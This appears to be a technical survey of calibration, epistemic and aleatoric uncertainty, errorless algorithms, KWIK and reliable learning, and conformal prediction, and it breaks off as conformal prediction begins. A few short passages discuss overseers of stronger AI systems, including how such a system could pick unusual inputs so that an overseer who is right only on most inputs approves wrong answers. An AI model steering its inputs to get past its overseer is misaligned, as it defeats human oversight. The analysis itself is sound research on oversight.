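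Let $p^*$ be the probability that a randomly chosen doctor orders a cast for a given scan, and let $p$ be the average of $p^*$ over the 1,000 scans. Then

$$p(1-p) = \mathbb{E}[p^*(1-p^*)] + \operatorname{Var}(p^*).$$

The left-hand side is the expected Brier score of a calibrated program on these scans. The average of $p^*(1-p^*)$ is its aleatoric part and the variance of $p^*$ is its epistemic part. The total is 0.25 for both kinds of scan, but it is entirely aleatoric for the ambiguous scans and entirely epistemic for the clear ones. A calibration test or a Brier score shows only the total.

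Collecting more scans doesn't help if each comes with only one doctor's decision, because about half of the decisions will be "yes" in both situations. A better program might learn to recognise the fractures and split the group in two, which would prove that some of the uncertainty was epistemic. But failing to find a split doesn't prove that the uncertainty is all due to chance. A perfect split exists for the random-looking labels made with a secret key, but no efficient program can find it without the key.

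### Asking twice

A second opinion on each scan helps separate ignorance from chance, because two independent doctors agree about half the time on the ambiguous scans and always agree on the clear ones. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) use this idea to train a model to predict two independent answers to each question, allowing it to see one before predicting the other. They compare the model to a student who peeks at someone else's answer, which helps only if the student doesn't already know it.

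Call a model calibrated on pairs if its forecast for each pair of answers is right on average over the questions it can't tell apart. For two tosses of the same coin, its forecast of two heads, $\hat p(HH)$, must then equal the average of $(p^*)^2$, where $p^*$ is now the coin's own probability of heads. Subtracting the square of the forecast for one toss gives

$$\hat p(HH) - \hat p(H)^2 = \mathbb{E}[(p^*)^2] - \mathbb{E}[p^*]^2 = \operatorname{Var}(p^*).$$

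So the model's own forecasts are enough to calculate the epistemic variance, although nobody observes $p^*$. Johnson and colleagues prove this for any number of possible answers, with a table of covariances in place of the single variance. They call a model second-order calibrated if its probabilities and covariances are right for the questions it can't tell apart, and they show that this is equivalent to being calibrated on pairs.

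The table shows three bags of coins. A model that can't tell the coins in a bag apart should forecast 50 percent for a single toss of a coin from any of the three bags.

| Coins in the bag | Forecast of two heads | Forecast of heads after seeing heads | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fair | 25% | 50% | 0 |
| Half land heads 90% of the time, half 10% | 41% | 82% | 0.16 |
| Half two-headed, half two-tailed | 50% | 100% | 0.25 |

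The square root of 0.16 is 0.4, and every coin in the middle bag is 40 percentage points away from 50 percent. More generally, if the variance is $V$, at most a share $\beta$ of the coins can be $\sqrt{V/\beta}$ or more away from the forecast. With a variance of 0.0005, for example, at least 95 percent of the coins are within ten percentage points of the forecast.

A sentence can be improbable simply because there are many other ways to say something true. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on true statements about digits of π, such as "That's an even number", with more statements about early digits than late ones. They divided each sentence's probability by its probability after the model had seen the same sentence given as an answer. Suppose a sentence is true of one digit in ten, and the training text uses it with probability $q$ whenever it is true. A model that knows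 nothing about the digit gives the sentence a probability of $q/10$ at first and $q$ after seeing it, so the ratio is 0.1 whatever $q$ is. For digit 2,506, which the model had not learned, the ratio was 0.09 for a sentence spelling the digit as "seven" and 0.53 for the sentence calling it even.

If the model is calibrated on pairs, the share of false statements is at most one minus the average ratio. The measured error rates were usually slightly below this limit. But some ratios were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and a few reached 10,000 or more. Johnson and colleagues attribute these ratios to the difficulty of being calibrated over all possible pairs of sentences.

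The method did better on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with labels from more than 50 people per image. In a hard version with scrambled images, the best pair model estimated its average squared error at 0.153, close to the true figure of 0.150. The usual alternative is an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose disagreement is used to measure ignorance. An ensemble of eight networks estimated its error at 0.014 when the true figure was 0.148, presumably because the networks shared most of their mistakes.

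The two answers have to be independent. If someone records one answer twice, the copies always agree and all uncertainty looks epistemic. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) proves that a model trained on such copies can estimate only total uncertainty. Two doctors who learned the same mistake would also agree, so the method measures how well a model matches the source of its answers, which may be wrong. Some questions can't have a second answer, such as whether a particular patient survives five years.

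### More than two answers

Pairs of tosses are enough to estimate the variance of $p^*$ but not its whole distribution. The variance is 0.16 in the middle bag, and also in a new bag where 32 percent of the coins are two-headed, 32 percent are two-tailed and 36 percent are fair. An expert who recognised every coin could improve every forecast for the middle bag without ever being certain, whereas in the new bag the expert would be certain about 64 percent of the coins and no help with the rest. Three tosses per coin can't distinguish the bags, but four can, because all four land heads 32.8 percent of the time in the middle bag and 34.25 percent in the new one.

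Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues therefore ask for forecasts that describe the whole mixture, such as "half of these questions have a 90 percent chance of a yes, and half have a 10 percent chance". A forecaster is higher-order calibrated if, among the questions that receive the same forecast, the true probabilities match the forecast mixture. Its estimate of the aleatoric uncertainty, the part due to chance, is then right on average for those questions. The proof requires no assumptions about how the answers are produced.

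Each question needs $k$ independent answers, and the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many answers per question. The number of questions needed can also grow quickly with $k$. With ten possible labels, an error of 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, the paper's bound is about 8,200 questions for each distinct forecast when every question has two answers, and 12.8 million when every question has ten. Fewer questions may be enough, and two answers per question are enough for the Brier-score split described above.

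In an experiment on CIFAR-10H, the estimates of aleatoric uncertainty kept improving as the number of labels per image rose above two. The images with the most epistemic uncertainty were mainly oddly angled or tightly cropped pictures that people recognised easily. Those with the most aleatoric uncertainty were mostly poor pictures on which the human labellers disagreed. A program that can distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty can select which images to send to a person.

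### Using a larger model as the expert

Ordinary text rarely provides a second answer, because it shows only one continuation of each passage. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) used a larger model instead. The words "Vänern is the largest lake in" have essentially one correct continuation, while "Vänern is" has many. A small model may be uncertain in both places, but a large one should be uncertain only after "Vänern is". Ahdritz and colleagues asked whether the small model's internal activations already reflect this difference.

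Their main experiments used versions of Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion and 65 billion parameters. The text came from Wikipedia articles written after the models' training data ended, so that the large model could not have memorised it. The researchers selected tokens (words or parts of words) where the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits, about the uncertainty of a choice among four to eight equally likely options. They labelled the uncertainty epistemic if the large model's entropy was near zero, and aleatoric if it was also between 2 and 3 bits. They excluded the cases in between. They then trained a linear probe, essentially a weighted sum of the small model's activations, to predict the label.

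The probe was right 85 percent of the time on a test set with equal numbers of both labels, compared with 55 percent for the best rule based on the small model's entropy alone. Given one token of each type, it ranked them correctly 93 percent of the time. The probe was trained only on Wikipedia, and that second figure fell to 79 percent on computer code and 81 percent on European Parliament proceedings. Accuracy on Wikipedia dropped to about 75 percent when the researchers put the in-between cases back.

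This suggests that a small model contains a good deal of information about what a model nine times its size would know, and that reading out that information takes almost no computation. But the labels use the large model as ground truth, so they count its ignorance as chance and its confident mistakes as knowledge.

The same paper also tests a version of peeking that needs no training. The method puts one of the small model's own guesses into the prompt, as if it came from another document, and measures how readily the model copies it. A model should copy more when it lacks knowledge than when many continuations are possible. With the same two LLaMA models, the method ranked 68 percent of the pairs correctly, compared with 56 percent for entropy. On Pythia, another family of models, it did no better than entropy.

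In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (November 2026), Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo trained similar probes to predict how far a model's forecast was from that of a much larger one. For the largest models in three of four public families, the probe did worse than always guessing the average. This shows that one can't count on such a probe working in a new setting. It doesn't refute the 2024 result, because estimating the size of a gap is harder than sorting clear cases into two classes, and these probes had only 1,152 training examples.

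### Disagreement and ambiguity

In the same test, disagreement between two or three models of similar size was the best predictor of the gap for all four model families. For the largest Qwen models, it explained 54 percent of the variation in the gap, compared with 10 percent for a single model's entropy.

But disagreement doesn't reveal mistakes that all the models share. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues divide a model's avoidable loss into the part that combining several models would remove, which their disagreement reveals, and the part that would remain. They project that at a trillion parameters, disagreement would reveal only 13 to 33 percent of the total, depending on the model family. The share seems to grow with model size, though the estimates depend on how predictable text is in principle, which nobody knows. Ensembles also take a lot of compute because the models need separate training.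 If the models share the first half of training, about 63 percent of their disagreement disappears.

Asking one model the same question several times takes less computation. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) tested models small enough to run on a laptop. In 32 of 35 combinations of model and dataset, the average entropy of their tokens was practically zero, whether the answers were right or wrong. Sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning gave a useful measure of uncertainty. Passing the uncertain questions to a much better model then raised accuracy by 26 percentage points on average, while passing them to a weaker model from the same family added only 3. A small model may therefore have usable information about its limits that doesn't appear in its token probabilities and takes extra computation to extract.

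Repeated answers from one model are not independent evidence about the world. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that correct answers look uncertain when a question has several of them, and that models often choose one reading of an ambiguous question and answer it consistently, which looks like knowledge. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, found that methods for estimating uncertainty that work well on unambiguous questions perform almost at random on ambiguous ones. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) proposes examining the possible readings of a question before generating answers. This could show whether the user needs to clarify the question, which no expert could do for them.

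### The price of a second answer

Even forecaster A, which gives 60 percent to every question, can be second-order calibrated. It needs one more number, the rate at which two independent answers to the same question agree. If they always agree, all of A's uncertainty is epistemic and it should report a variance of 0.24. If they agree 52 percent of the time, as two tosses of a 60 percent coin would, it should report a variance of zero. This takes hardly any more computation than ordinary calibration, but it needs a second independent label for each sampled question. The agreement rate also doesn't show which questions an expert could settle. To identify those, a forecaster has to distinguish between questions, which requires more labels, help from a larger model or several training runs.

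An overseer judging whether an answer is correct may not need the second label. Such a question usually has one right answer, so all of the uncertainty is epistemic and the variance is $p(1-p)$. But the answer may still be unknown to everyone available, as with a digit of π that no computer can reach. To find out whether a particular judge would help, the overseer has to test that judge on questions whose answers it can check, which again requires labelled examples.

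## Abstaining without ever being wrong

Forecaster B avoided every error by giving up half of its coverage. The problem determines how much coverage a system can keep without ever being wrong, and what resources that requires.

Complexity theorists have studied how much computation it takes to never be wrong when abstaining is allowed, and learning theorists have studied how many labelled examples it takes. Both have mostly found that never being wrong takes more computation or more examples than being right nearly always, but a result in learning theory seems to suggest the opposite.

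### Right on nearly all inputs

Suppose we toss a fair coin for each pair among a million people to decide whether the two are friends, then ask a program whether any 40 of them are all friends with one another. The program can answer "no" without looking at the friendships and practically never be wrong, because the expected number of such groups is below $10^{-42}$. But it would also answer "no" if someone had secretly made 40 of these people all friends with one another.

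Lecture notes for *CSI 5138* (2023), a computational complexity course at the University of Ottawa, use this problem to explain the difference between error-prone and errorless algorithms. An error-prone algorithm always answers and is wrong on a small share of inputs, while an errorless algorithm is never wrong but abstains on a small share of inputs.

An efficient errorless algorithm exists for very large groups of friends. It writes the friendships as a square table, with 1 for each pair of friends, −1 for every other pair, and 1s along the diagonal. It then computes the table's spectral norm, which is the most that multiplying by the table can stretch a list of numbers. If $k$ people are all friends with each other, the norm is at least $k$. For random friendships among $n$ people, the norm is almost always at most $10\sqrt n$, or 10,000 for a million people. If the norm is at most 10,000,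 the algorithm rules out any group of more than 10,000 mutual friends, and otherwise it abstains. This doesn't help with groups of 40. According to the notes, nobody knew an efficient errorless algorithm for some of the sizes at which a blind "no" is nearly always right.

The notes describe a similar gap for random 3SAT, a kind of logic puzzle with $n$ yes/no variables and $m$ conditions. Each condition picks three variables at random and forbids one of the eight ways to set them. The expected number of solutions is $2^n(7/8)^m$, which shrinks towards zero once $m$ exceeds $6n$. So with 10,000 variables and at least 60,000 conditions, the answer "unsolvable" is almost certainly right. The best efficient errorless algorithm in the notes needs about $n^{1.5}$ conditions, or a million. A method by Feige, Kim and Ofek needs only about $n^{1.4}$, or 400,000, but someone must supply a short certificate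 for the puzzle.

Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, give the standard definitions. Let $L(x)$ be the right answer to input $x$, and let $D_n$ be a probability distribution over inputs of size $n$. An errorless algorithm $A$ receives a permitted failure rate $\delta$ along with the input, runs in time polynomial in $n/\delta$, and satisfies

$$A(x)\in\{L(x),\bot\}\ \text{ for every } x, \qquad \Pr_{x\sim D_n}[A(x)=\bot]\le\delta,$$

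where $\bot$ stands for "I don't know". The class AvgP contains every problem, paired with a distribution, that has such an algorithm. The class HeurP requires only that $\Pr[A(x)\neq L(x)]\le\delta$. At a $\delta$ of 1 percent, an errorless algorithm has a selective error of zero and a coverage of at least 99 percent. An error-prone one can have full coverage, with up to 1 percent of its answers wrong.

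Bogdanov and Trevisan show that AvgP can also be described without mentioning abstention, as the class of problems with an algorithm that is always right and usually fast. "Usually fast" means that the chance of needing more than $t$ steps is at most $p(n)/t^{\varepsilon}$, for some polynomial $p$ and some $\varepsilon>0$. Such an algorithm becomes an errorless one if it is stopped at a time limit and outputs "I don't know" when it hasn't finished. Conversely, an errorless algorithm becomes one that is always right and usually fast if it is run with a $\delta$ of 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on until it answers. It has to answer eventually, because it cannot abstain on an input whose probability is greater than $\delta$. So an abstention here always means that the algorithm needs more time, as with a digit of π that nobody has computed yet.

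Replacing each abstention with a guess turns an errorless algorithm into an error-prone one. If the guess is a coin toss, an abstention rate of 2 percent becomes an expected error rate of 1 percent. The reverse is much harder, because an error-prone algorithm doesn't mark its mistakes. The complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo asked whether this reverse conversion is possible for NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a program can check quickly. The friendship problem is in NP because a list of 40 names proves that the group exists.

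### Checking the answers

One way to make an error-prone algorithm errorless is to check each answer and withhold those that fail. This works very well for the discrete logarithm, a problem used in cryptography. Someone raises a number $g$ to the power $y$, keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime, and publishes the result $h$. The task is to find $y$.

Suppose an algorithm succeeds for only 1 percent of the possible values of $h$ and outputs nonsense for the rest. Given any $h$, we can choose a random number $r$, run the algorithm on $h\cdot g^r$, and subtract $r$ from its output. We then check the result by raising $g$ to that power and comparing it with $h$. Since $h\cdot g^r$ is equally likely to be any of the possible values, each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, and 500 attempts, each with a new $r$, find the answer more than 99 percent of the time. The combined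 procedure never outputs a wrong answer because it outputs only results that pass the check.

Some yes/no questions also have answers that a program can check. One example is whether 7,614,829, the number on Kosoy's licence plate, has an even number of prime factors. The factors 271 and 28,099 prove that it does, because a program can quickly multiply them and confirm that both are prime. A list of prime factors also serves as proof when the count is odd, and each number has only one such list.

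In *Errorless Versus Error-Prone Average-Case Complexity* (2022), Hirahara and Santhanam studied the class of problems whose "yes" and "no" answers all have a unique, quickly checkable proof. They showed that if efficient error-prone algorithms can solve every problem in this class on average, over inputs that an efficient program can generate, then so can efficient errorless algorithms.

They also proved an equivalence for P, the class of problems that have efficient algorithms, when the solver is a much weaker device, a circuit whose number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If such shallow circuits can solve every problem in P with few errors, they can also do it with few abstentions and no errors.

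Both proofs use search problems where every input has a solution that an algorithm can check. For a problem in P, one can think of the solution as a complete record of the computation, since a shallow circuit can check all its steps at once. Suppose the record has a million bits and shallow circuits get each bit wrong on at most one input in 100 million. Then the whole record is right on at least 99 percent of inputs, and the circuit abstains whenever a check fails.

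This method fails for NP because a "no" answer may have no short proof. A list of names can prove that a group of 40 mutual friends exists, but no comparable list proves that there is no such group. Hirahara and Santhanam write that it is unclear how to define a suitable search problem for NP.

NP is a difficult case between easier ones. For some larger classes, such as the problems solvable in exponential time, researchers can already turn an algorithm that is right on most inputs and wrong on the rest into one that is right on all of them, so abstention is unnecessary.

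### Using a solver to check itself

If a "no" has no short proof, one can still test it by asking the same solver further questions. An instance checker is an efficient program that does this, given an input $x$ and access to a solver of unknown quality. If the solver is always right, the checker outputs the right answer with high probability. If the solver is bad, the checker may output "I don't know", but it must almost never output a wrong answer, no matter how the solver was designed to mislead it.

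Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan, who introduced instance checkers, asked whether one exists for the NP-complete problems, the hardest in NP. As of 2022, nobody had found one. The known methods need a more powerful solver that can count the solutions to a problem as well as tell whether any exist.

Hirahara and Santhanam consider an easier goal, a checker that may abstain on a small share of inputs even when the solver is perfect. They prove that such checkers exist for NP-complete problems if and only if a general procedure can turn error-prone algorithms for NP into errorless ones. The theorem covers procedures whose queries to the solver are all fixed in advance, and it allows both the procedure and the checker a short piece of advice for each input size. It does not cover procedures that inspect the solver's code.

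We can build the procedure from a checker by running the checker with the error-prone algorithm as its solver. Suppose the checker sends the solver 1,000 questions, and we want the procedure to abstain on at most 1 percent of inputs. If the algorithm is wrong on at most five in a million of those questions, all 1,000 answers are right at least 99.5 percent of the time. The algorithm's mistakes then take up at most half of the 1 percent limit, which leaves the other half for the checker's own abstentions. When the algorithm makes a mistake, the checker guards against a wrong output.

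The other direction needs an extra step, because the procedure is guaranteed to work only with a solver that is right on most inputs, while a checker must work with any solver. The checker therefore tests the solver first, using a method by Mahmoody and Xiao. The method requires, as advice, the share of inputs whose answer is "yes". The tester draws random inputs and asks for a proof of each "yes". If the share is 60 percent but the solver supplies valid proofs for only 50 percent of the inputs, it must be failing to prove a "yes" on about another 10 percent. Without the advice, the tester couldn't tell a missing proof from a genuine "no".

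This is the same number that forecaster A had, and it is surprisingly useful. Hirahara and Santhanam use the test to build an error-prone checker for every NP-complete problem. The checker tests the solver, returns the solver's answer if the solver does well, and otherwise abstains. But a solver that passes the test can still be wrong on the given input. An overseer in this position can audit a stronger system's overall record with one number and a sample of questions, but confirming a single "no" may require a checker that nobody knows how to build.

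### Why the gap is hard to close

Hirahara and Nanashima (2022), in *Finding Errorless Pessiland in Error-Prone Heuristica*, found an obstacle to proving that the two notions are equivalent for NP. They constructed an oracle, an imaginary black box that every program may consult, relative to which

$$\text{DistNP}\subseteq\text{HeurP}, \qquad \text{DistNP}\not\subseteq\text{AvgSIZE}\bigl[2^{o(n/\log n)}\bigr].$$

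DistNP contains the problems in NP, each paired with a distribution that an efficient program can sample. In this imaginary world, efficient error-prone algorithms solve all of them. But at least one has no errorless circuits of size $2^{o(n/\log n)}$, where $o(n/\log n)$ stands for any exponent that grows more slowly than $n/\log n$. For that problem, replacing wrong answers with abstentions would therefore take nearly exponential computation.

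The two notions may still be equivalent in the real world, where no such black box exists. But many standard arguments in complexity theory would still hold if every program had access to the same black box, and no argument of that kind can prove the equivalence.

Another obstacle comes from cryptography, which depends on one-way functions. These are easy to compute, but no efficient program can reverse them with more than a negligible chance of success. Multiplying two large primes is a popular candidate. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and researchers would like to derive their existence from a weaker assumption, such as EXP ≠ BPP, which means that some problems solvable in exponential time cannot be solved in polynomial time, even by programs that make random choices.

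Liu and Pass (2023), in *Toward Basing Cryptography on the Hardness of EXP*, connected the two statements through a problem about compressing strings. The Levin–Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is

$$Kt(x)=\min\,(\text{length of the program}+\log_2 \text{of its running time}),$$

taken over all programs that print $x$. For example, if a program of 100 bits prints a string of 1,000 bits after $2^{100}$ steps, the complexity of the string is at most 200. The problem is to decide whether a random string has a complexity of at most $k$. Liu and Pass proved that

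- no efficient error-prone algorithm solves this problem if and only if one-way functions exist;
- no efficient errorless algorithm solves it if and only if EXP ≠ BPP.

If every efficient error-prone algorithm for this one problem could be shown to yield an efficient errorless one, then EXP ≠ BPP would imply that one-way functions exist. Here, one-way functions need to be hard to reverse only for infinitely many input lengths, and efficient algorithms may make random choices.

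Pseudorandom generators help explain why the errorless version is so much harder. A generator stretches a short seed into a long string that looks random. Its outputs all have low complexity, because the generator and the seed together form a short program that produces the string. An errorless algorithm has to recognise most random strings as complex but can never call the generator's outputs complex, so it can be used to tell those outputs from random strings. An error-prone algorithm could be wrong about every one of the outputs and still be right about most strings, since the outputs are a tiny share of all strings.

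The difference between never being wrong and rarely being wrong also matters to an overseer when a stronger system chooses which answers to submit. By choosing unusual inputs, the system could make an errorless overseer abstain more often, but it couldn't get a wrong answer approved. If the overseer is only right on 99.9 percent of random inputs, the system could choose inputs from the remaining 0.1 percent and get wrong answers approved.

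Liu and Pass call the gap between their two statements "seemingly 'minor'", but closing it would also prove that P ≠ NP, the most famous open question in the field. Suppose that P = NP. Then one-way functions don't exist, so an efficient error-prone algorithm solves the compression problem. If the existence of such an algorithm always implied an errorless one, EXP would equal BPP. But P = NP also implies that BPP = P, so EXP would equal P, which a theorem from the 1960s rules out. Liu and Pass note that this could mean the gap will be very hard to close, or that it offers a new way to try to prove P ≠ NP.

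An October 2026 paper leaves this question unresolved. In *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) ask whether errorless algorithms that succeed on most inputs lead to algorithms that succeed on all of them. For the polynomial hierarchy, a family of problems that includes NP, they show that this is equivalent to a question about two versions of a compression problem. Another of their theorems establishes one statement separately for errorless and error-prone algorithms, but it gives no way to turn an error-prone algorithm into an errorless one.

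Hirahara proved in 2021 that efficient errorless algorithms for the whole polynomial hierarchy would lead to algorithms that are right on every input and run in time $2^{O(n/\log n)}$.

### Answering only where every surviving rule agrees

A learner has to infer the rule behind the answers, so more computing time alone may not remove its uncertainty. But a learner can help with purely computational problems too. A method by Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz, described in the University of Ottawa notes, would use a learner to prove that random logic puzzles are unsolvable.

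The algorithm cuts a puzzle into pieces labelled 1 and mixes them with pieces of new random puzzles labelled 0. If the original puzzle has a solution, that solution predicts the labels, because it satisfies every piece labelled 1 and almost none of the others, so a good learner will predict them well. If the original puzzle is itself random, the labels are unpredictable. When the learner fails, the algorithm can therefore answer "unsolvable" with very little risk of being wrong. If no efficient errorless algorithm exists for these puzzles, then some fairly simple rules are infeasible to learn.

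In 1988, Ronald Rivest and Robert Sloan proposed a standard that requires a learner to be "reliable", meaning that every answer it gives is right, and "probably useful", meaning that it is unlikely to abstain on many inputs. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener later analysed a natural way to meet this standard. The learner keeps every rule that fits all the examples so far and answers only where those rules agree. If the true rule is among the candidates, it is never discarded, so any answer the remaining rules agree on must be right. Where they disagree, the learner abstains because any answer could be wrong.

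Suppose a drug is safe up to a limit of 1, 2, 3 or 4 milligrams, and the learner has to say whether a given dose is safe. At first it can answer only for doses of 1 milligram or less, which are safe under all four limits, and for doses above 4, which are unsafe under all of them. If it then learns that 3 milligrams is safe, it can rule out the limits of 1 and 2. The remaining two limits disagree only about doses above 3 and up to 4 milligrams, so the learner abstains only on those.

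When the limit can be any number, a learner with $m$ random examples abstains, on average, on at most a fraction $2/(m+1)$ of new doses. It abstains on a new dose only if that dose is closer to the limit than every tested dose on the same side. At most two of the $m+1$ doses, old and new, can be the closest on their side, and the new dose is no more likely than any other to be one of them. With 99 examples, the learner's average coverage is therefore at least 98 percent.

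A small change to the problem can reduce the coverage to zero. Suppose the questions are points on a circle, and each possible rule is a straight line with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. If the whole circle lies on the "yes" side of the true line, every answer is "yes". But whatever examples the learner has seen, some line separates any new point from all of them, so the answer there could still be "no". To avoid any risk of error, the learner has to abstain on every new point, while a learner that guesses "yes" is always right.

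### The price of knowing what one knows

So far the examples and new questions came from the same source. The "knows what it knows" model, or KWIK, which Lihong Li and colleagues introduced, drops that assumption, so its guarantee survives any change in the source of the questions. An opponent may choose each question after seeing everything the learner has done. The learner must answer correctly or abstain, and it finds out the right answer only when it abstains. The measure of success is the total number of abstentions. (The full definition allows a small error in numerical answers and a small chance that the whole run fails.)

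With a finite list of candidate rules, the learner can again choose to answer only when all the remaining rules agree. Each time it abstains, the revealed answer eliminates at least one rule, so it abstains at most $|H|-1$ times, where $|H|$ is the number of rules. With the four drug limits, an opponent can force three abstentions by asking about 2, 3 and 4 milligrams in turn and revealing each time that the dose is safe.

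*The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) describes a problem where a KWIK learner may have to abstain exponentially many times. The problem is like a lock with $n$ switches that opens on exactly one of the $2^n$ settings. Each question asks whether a particular setting opens it. A learner that may make mistakes can answer "no" until it is wrong once, and from then on it knows the right setting. A KWIK learner can't rule out a setting it hasn't seen, so an opponent can make it abstain $2^n-1$ times to avoid that one mistake, which is 1,048,575 times for 20 switches.

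To avoid ever being wrong, the learner answers fewer cases and needs more labelled examples. Each decision takes very little computation, since the learner only checks whether it has seen the setting before. With other sets of rules, computation can also be a problem, because listing all the surviving rules may take exponential memory.

In general, allowing even one mistake greatly reduces the limit on abstentions. Suppose there are a million candidate rules and the learner sees the right answer after every question. It can follow the majority of the surviving rules when at most 1,000 disagree, and abstain otherwise. Each abstention then eliminates at least 1,000 rules, so the learner abstains at most 1,000 times before its first mistake. After that mistake, only the minority survives, leaving at most 1,000 rules and 999 further abstentions. With $k$ permitted mistakes, the same method abstains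 at most $(k+1)|H|^{1/(k+1)}$ times.

| Mistakes allowed | Abstentions with a million rules, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 5 | 60 |

A learner that always follows the majority of the remaining rules never abstains and makes at most 19 mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of those rules.

In some problems, a learner can avoid mistakes with little computation. Suppose a shop sells ten products at unknown prices, and the learner must predict the total for each basket. If one apple and one pear cost 3 euros, and one apple and two pears cost 5, the learner can work out the price of any basket of apples and pears. It abstains only when a basket is not a combination of earlier ones, which can happen at most ten times. Solving the equations takes little computation.

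Random errors in the totals greatly raise the limit on abstentions. For $n$ products and a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, the limit that Balsubramani reports grows like $n^3/\varepsilon^4$. With ten products and a tolerance of 0.1, that is ten million abstentions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the opponent has to fix all the questions in advance, the limit falls to about $n/\varepsilon^2$, or 1,000 in the same example.

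The guarantee of never being wrong also depends on the true rule being among the candidates. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, study the case where the true answers may differ from those of the best candidate rule on up to $l$ questions. For some finite sets of rules, any learner that abstains only a finite number of times must then make at least $l$ mistakes in the worst case. In the drug example, one patient with an unusual reaction could eliminate the correct limit, and the learner would then confidently give wrong answers.

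### When "unknown" makes learning easier

Most real data contain exceptions that no simple rule fits. An agnostic learner must still do nearly as well as the best rule in a class, which is often computationally infeasible. In 2009 Adam Kalai (later first author on OpenAI's hallucination paper), Varun Kanade and Yishay Mansour proposed an alternative called reliable learning.

A spam filter shows why reliable learning can be easier. Suppose the filter has a list of words and blocks any message containing one of them. Blocking a genuine message is much worse than letting spam through. A "positive reliable" learner must therefore block almost no genuine messages and catch nearly as much spam as the best list that blocks no genuine messages. It can do this by listing every word that doesn't appear in any of its examples of genuine messages. That best list contains only such words, so the learner's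 list catches all the spam that the best list does. With enough examples, it also blocks very few genuine messages.

An agnostic learner has to minimise total errors, so it must also consider words that appear mostly in spam but sometimes in genuine mail. How much each of these words helps depends on which others are on the list. The fastest general method known in 2014 took about $2^{\sqrt n}$ steps for $n$ words, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. For 10,000 words, that is $2^{100}$ steps, while the reliable learner needs only one pass through its examples.

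A fully reliable learner must avoid both false positives and false negatives, but it may output "unknown". It can be built from two learners, one whose "yes" answers are almost always right and one whose "no" answers are. It gives their answer when they agree and outputs "unknown" when they don't. Kalai, Kanade and Mansour also proved that for any fixed distribution of inputs, reliable learning is possible whenever agnostic learning is.

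Kanade and Thaler (2014), in *Distribution-Independent Reliable Learning*, found the first evidence that fully reliable learning may be strictly easier than agnostic learning. They studied majority rules, such as "the patient is ill if more than half of these $n$ symptoms are present". Efficient learners for these rules exist when there is no noise. With noise and an arbitrary distribution of inputs, their fully reliable learner takes about $2^{\sqrt n}$ steps, again ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. No agnostic learner known at the time had an exponent that grew more slowly than $n$. This compares the best known algorithms, so it doesn't rule out a faster agnostic learner. With 10,000 symptoms, even the fully reliable learner would need at least about $2^{100}$ steps.

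Their learner fits a polynomial to the examples, with "yes" as 1 and "no" as −1, and its running time depends mostly on the polynomial's degree. An agnostic learner of this type needs a polynomial that stays close to 1 on "yes" inputs and close to −1 on "no" inputs. For majority rules, the degree of that polynomial must grow in proportion to $n$. A positive reliable learner can use a polynomial that stays close to −1 on "no" inputs but has no upper limit on "yes" inputs. This reduces the degree to about $\sqrt n$.

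The polynomial can safely overshoot because the learner is compared only with rules whose "yes" is never wrong. Wherever such a rule gives a "yes", the label in the data is also "yes", so a very high value does no harm. An agnostic learner is compared with rules whose "yes" and "no" can both be wrong, so a single wrongly labelled example where the polynomial is enormous could distort the whole fit.

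This also explains why "unknown" can make learning easier here and harder in the KWIK model. Suppose a blood test gives a score from 0 to 10. Everyone who scores above 7 is ill, nobody below 3 is, and half of those in between are. Cutoffs at 3 and 7 give the same correct diagnosis for everyone outside the middle range. A fully reliable learner has to answer nearly as often as the two cutoffs agree, so it may answer "unknown" for everyone in the middle.

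Now suppose the laboratory mixes up 5 percent of samples at every score. Whatever pair of cutoffs the learner picks, it will make some errors if it answers for anyone, so it is allowed to output "unknown" for everybody. An agnostic learner would still have to find the best cutoff. Reliable learning is easier because it excuses the learner from the noisy cases that make agnostic learning so hard. KWIK learners and errorless algorithms don't have this advantage. They are usually compared with a learner or algorithm that solves the same problem but may make a few mistakes, and they have to avoid those mistakes as well.

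Reliable learning also relaxes "never wrong" to allow a small error rate $\varepsilon$ on inputs from a fixed distribution. This makes the lock with 20 switches easy. At an $\varepsilon$ of 1 percent, the learner can look at 460 random examples and then answer "no" to every setting it hasn't seen open the lock. If the right setting comes up more than 1 percent of the time, the learner has at least a 99 percent chance of having seen it. If it comes up less often, the learner's error rate is below 1 percent anyway. The learner never has to abstain, whereas the KWIK learner might have to abstain more than a million times. But an opponent who knows the lock and chooses the questions can keep asking about the right setting, and a learner that missed it in the examples and doesn't update its answers will be wrong every time.

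## Abstention guarantees that hold for any model

A developer can guarantee that a model rarely gives wrong answers, however little the model knows, by adjusting how readily it abstains. This takes labelled examples and hardly any computation. But the guarantee doesn't limit how often the model abstains, and a weak model may have to abstain on everything.

### A margin of error from held-out cases

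The guarantee comes from a method called conformal prediction, which is easiest to follow when the model predicts a number. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains it with a doctor who wants to tell patients how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The doctor has a model, which may be good or bad, that predicts this from a patient's age, symptoms and family history, and wants to give each patient a range that has a 95 percent chance of containing the true result.

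The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

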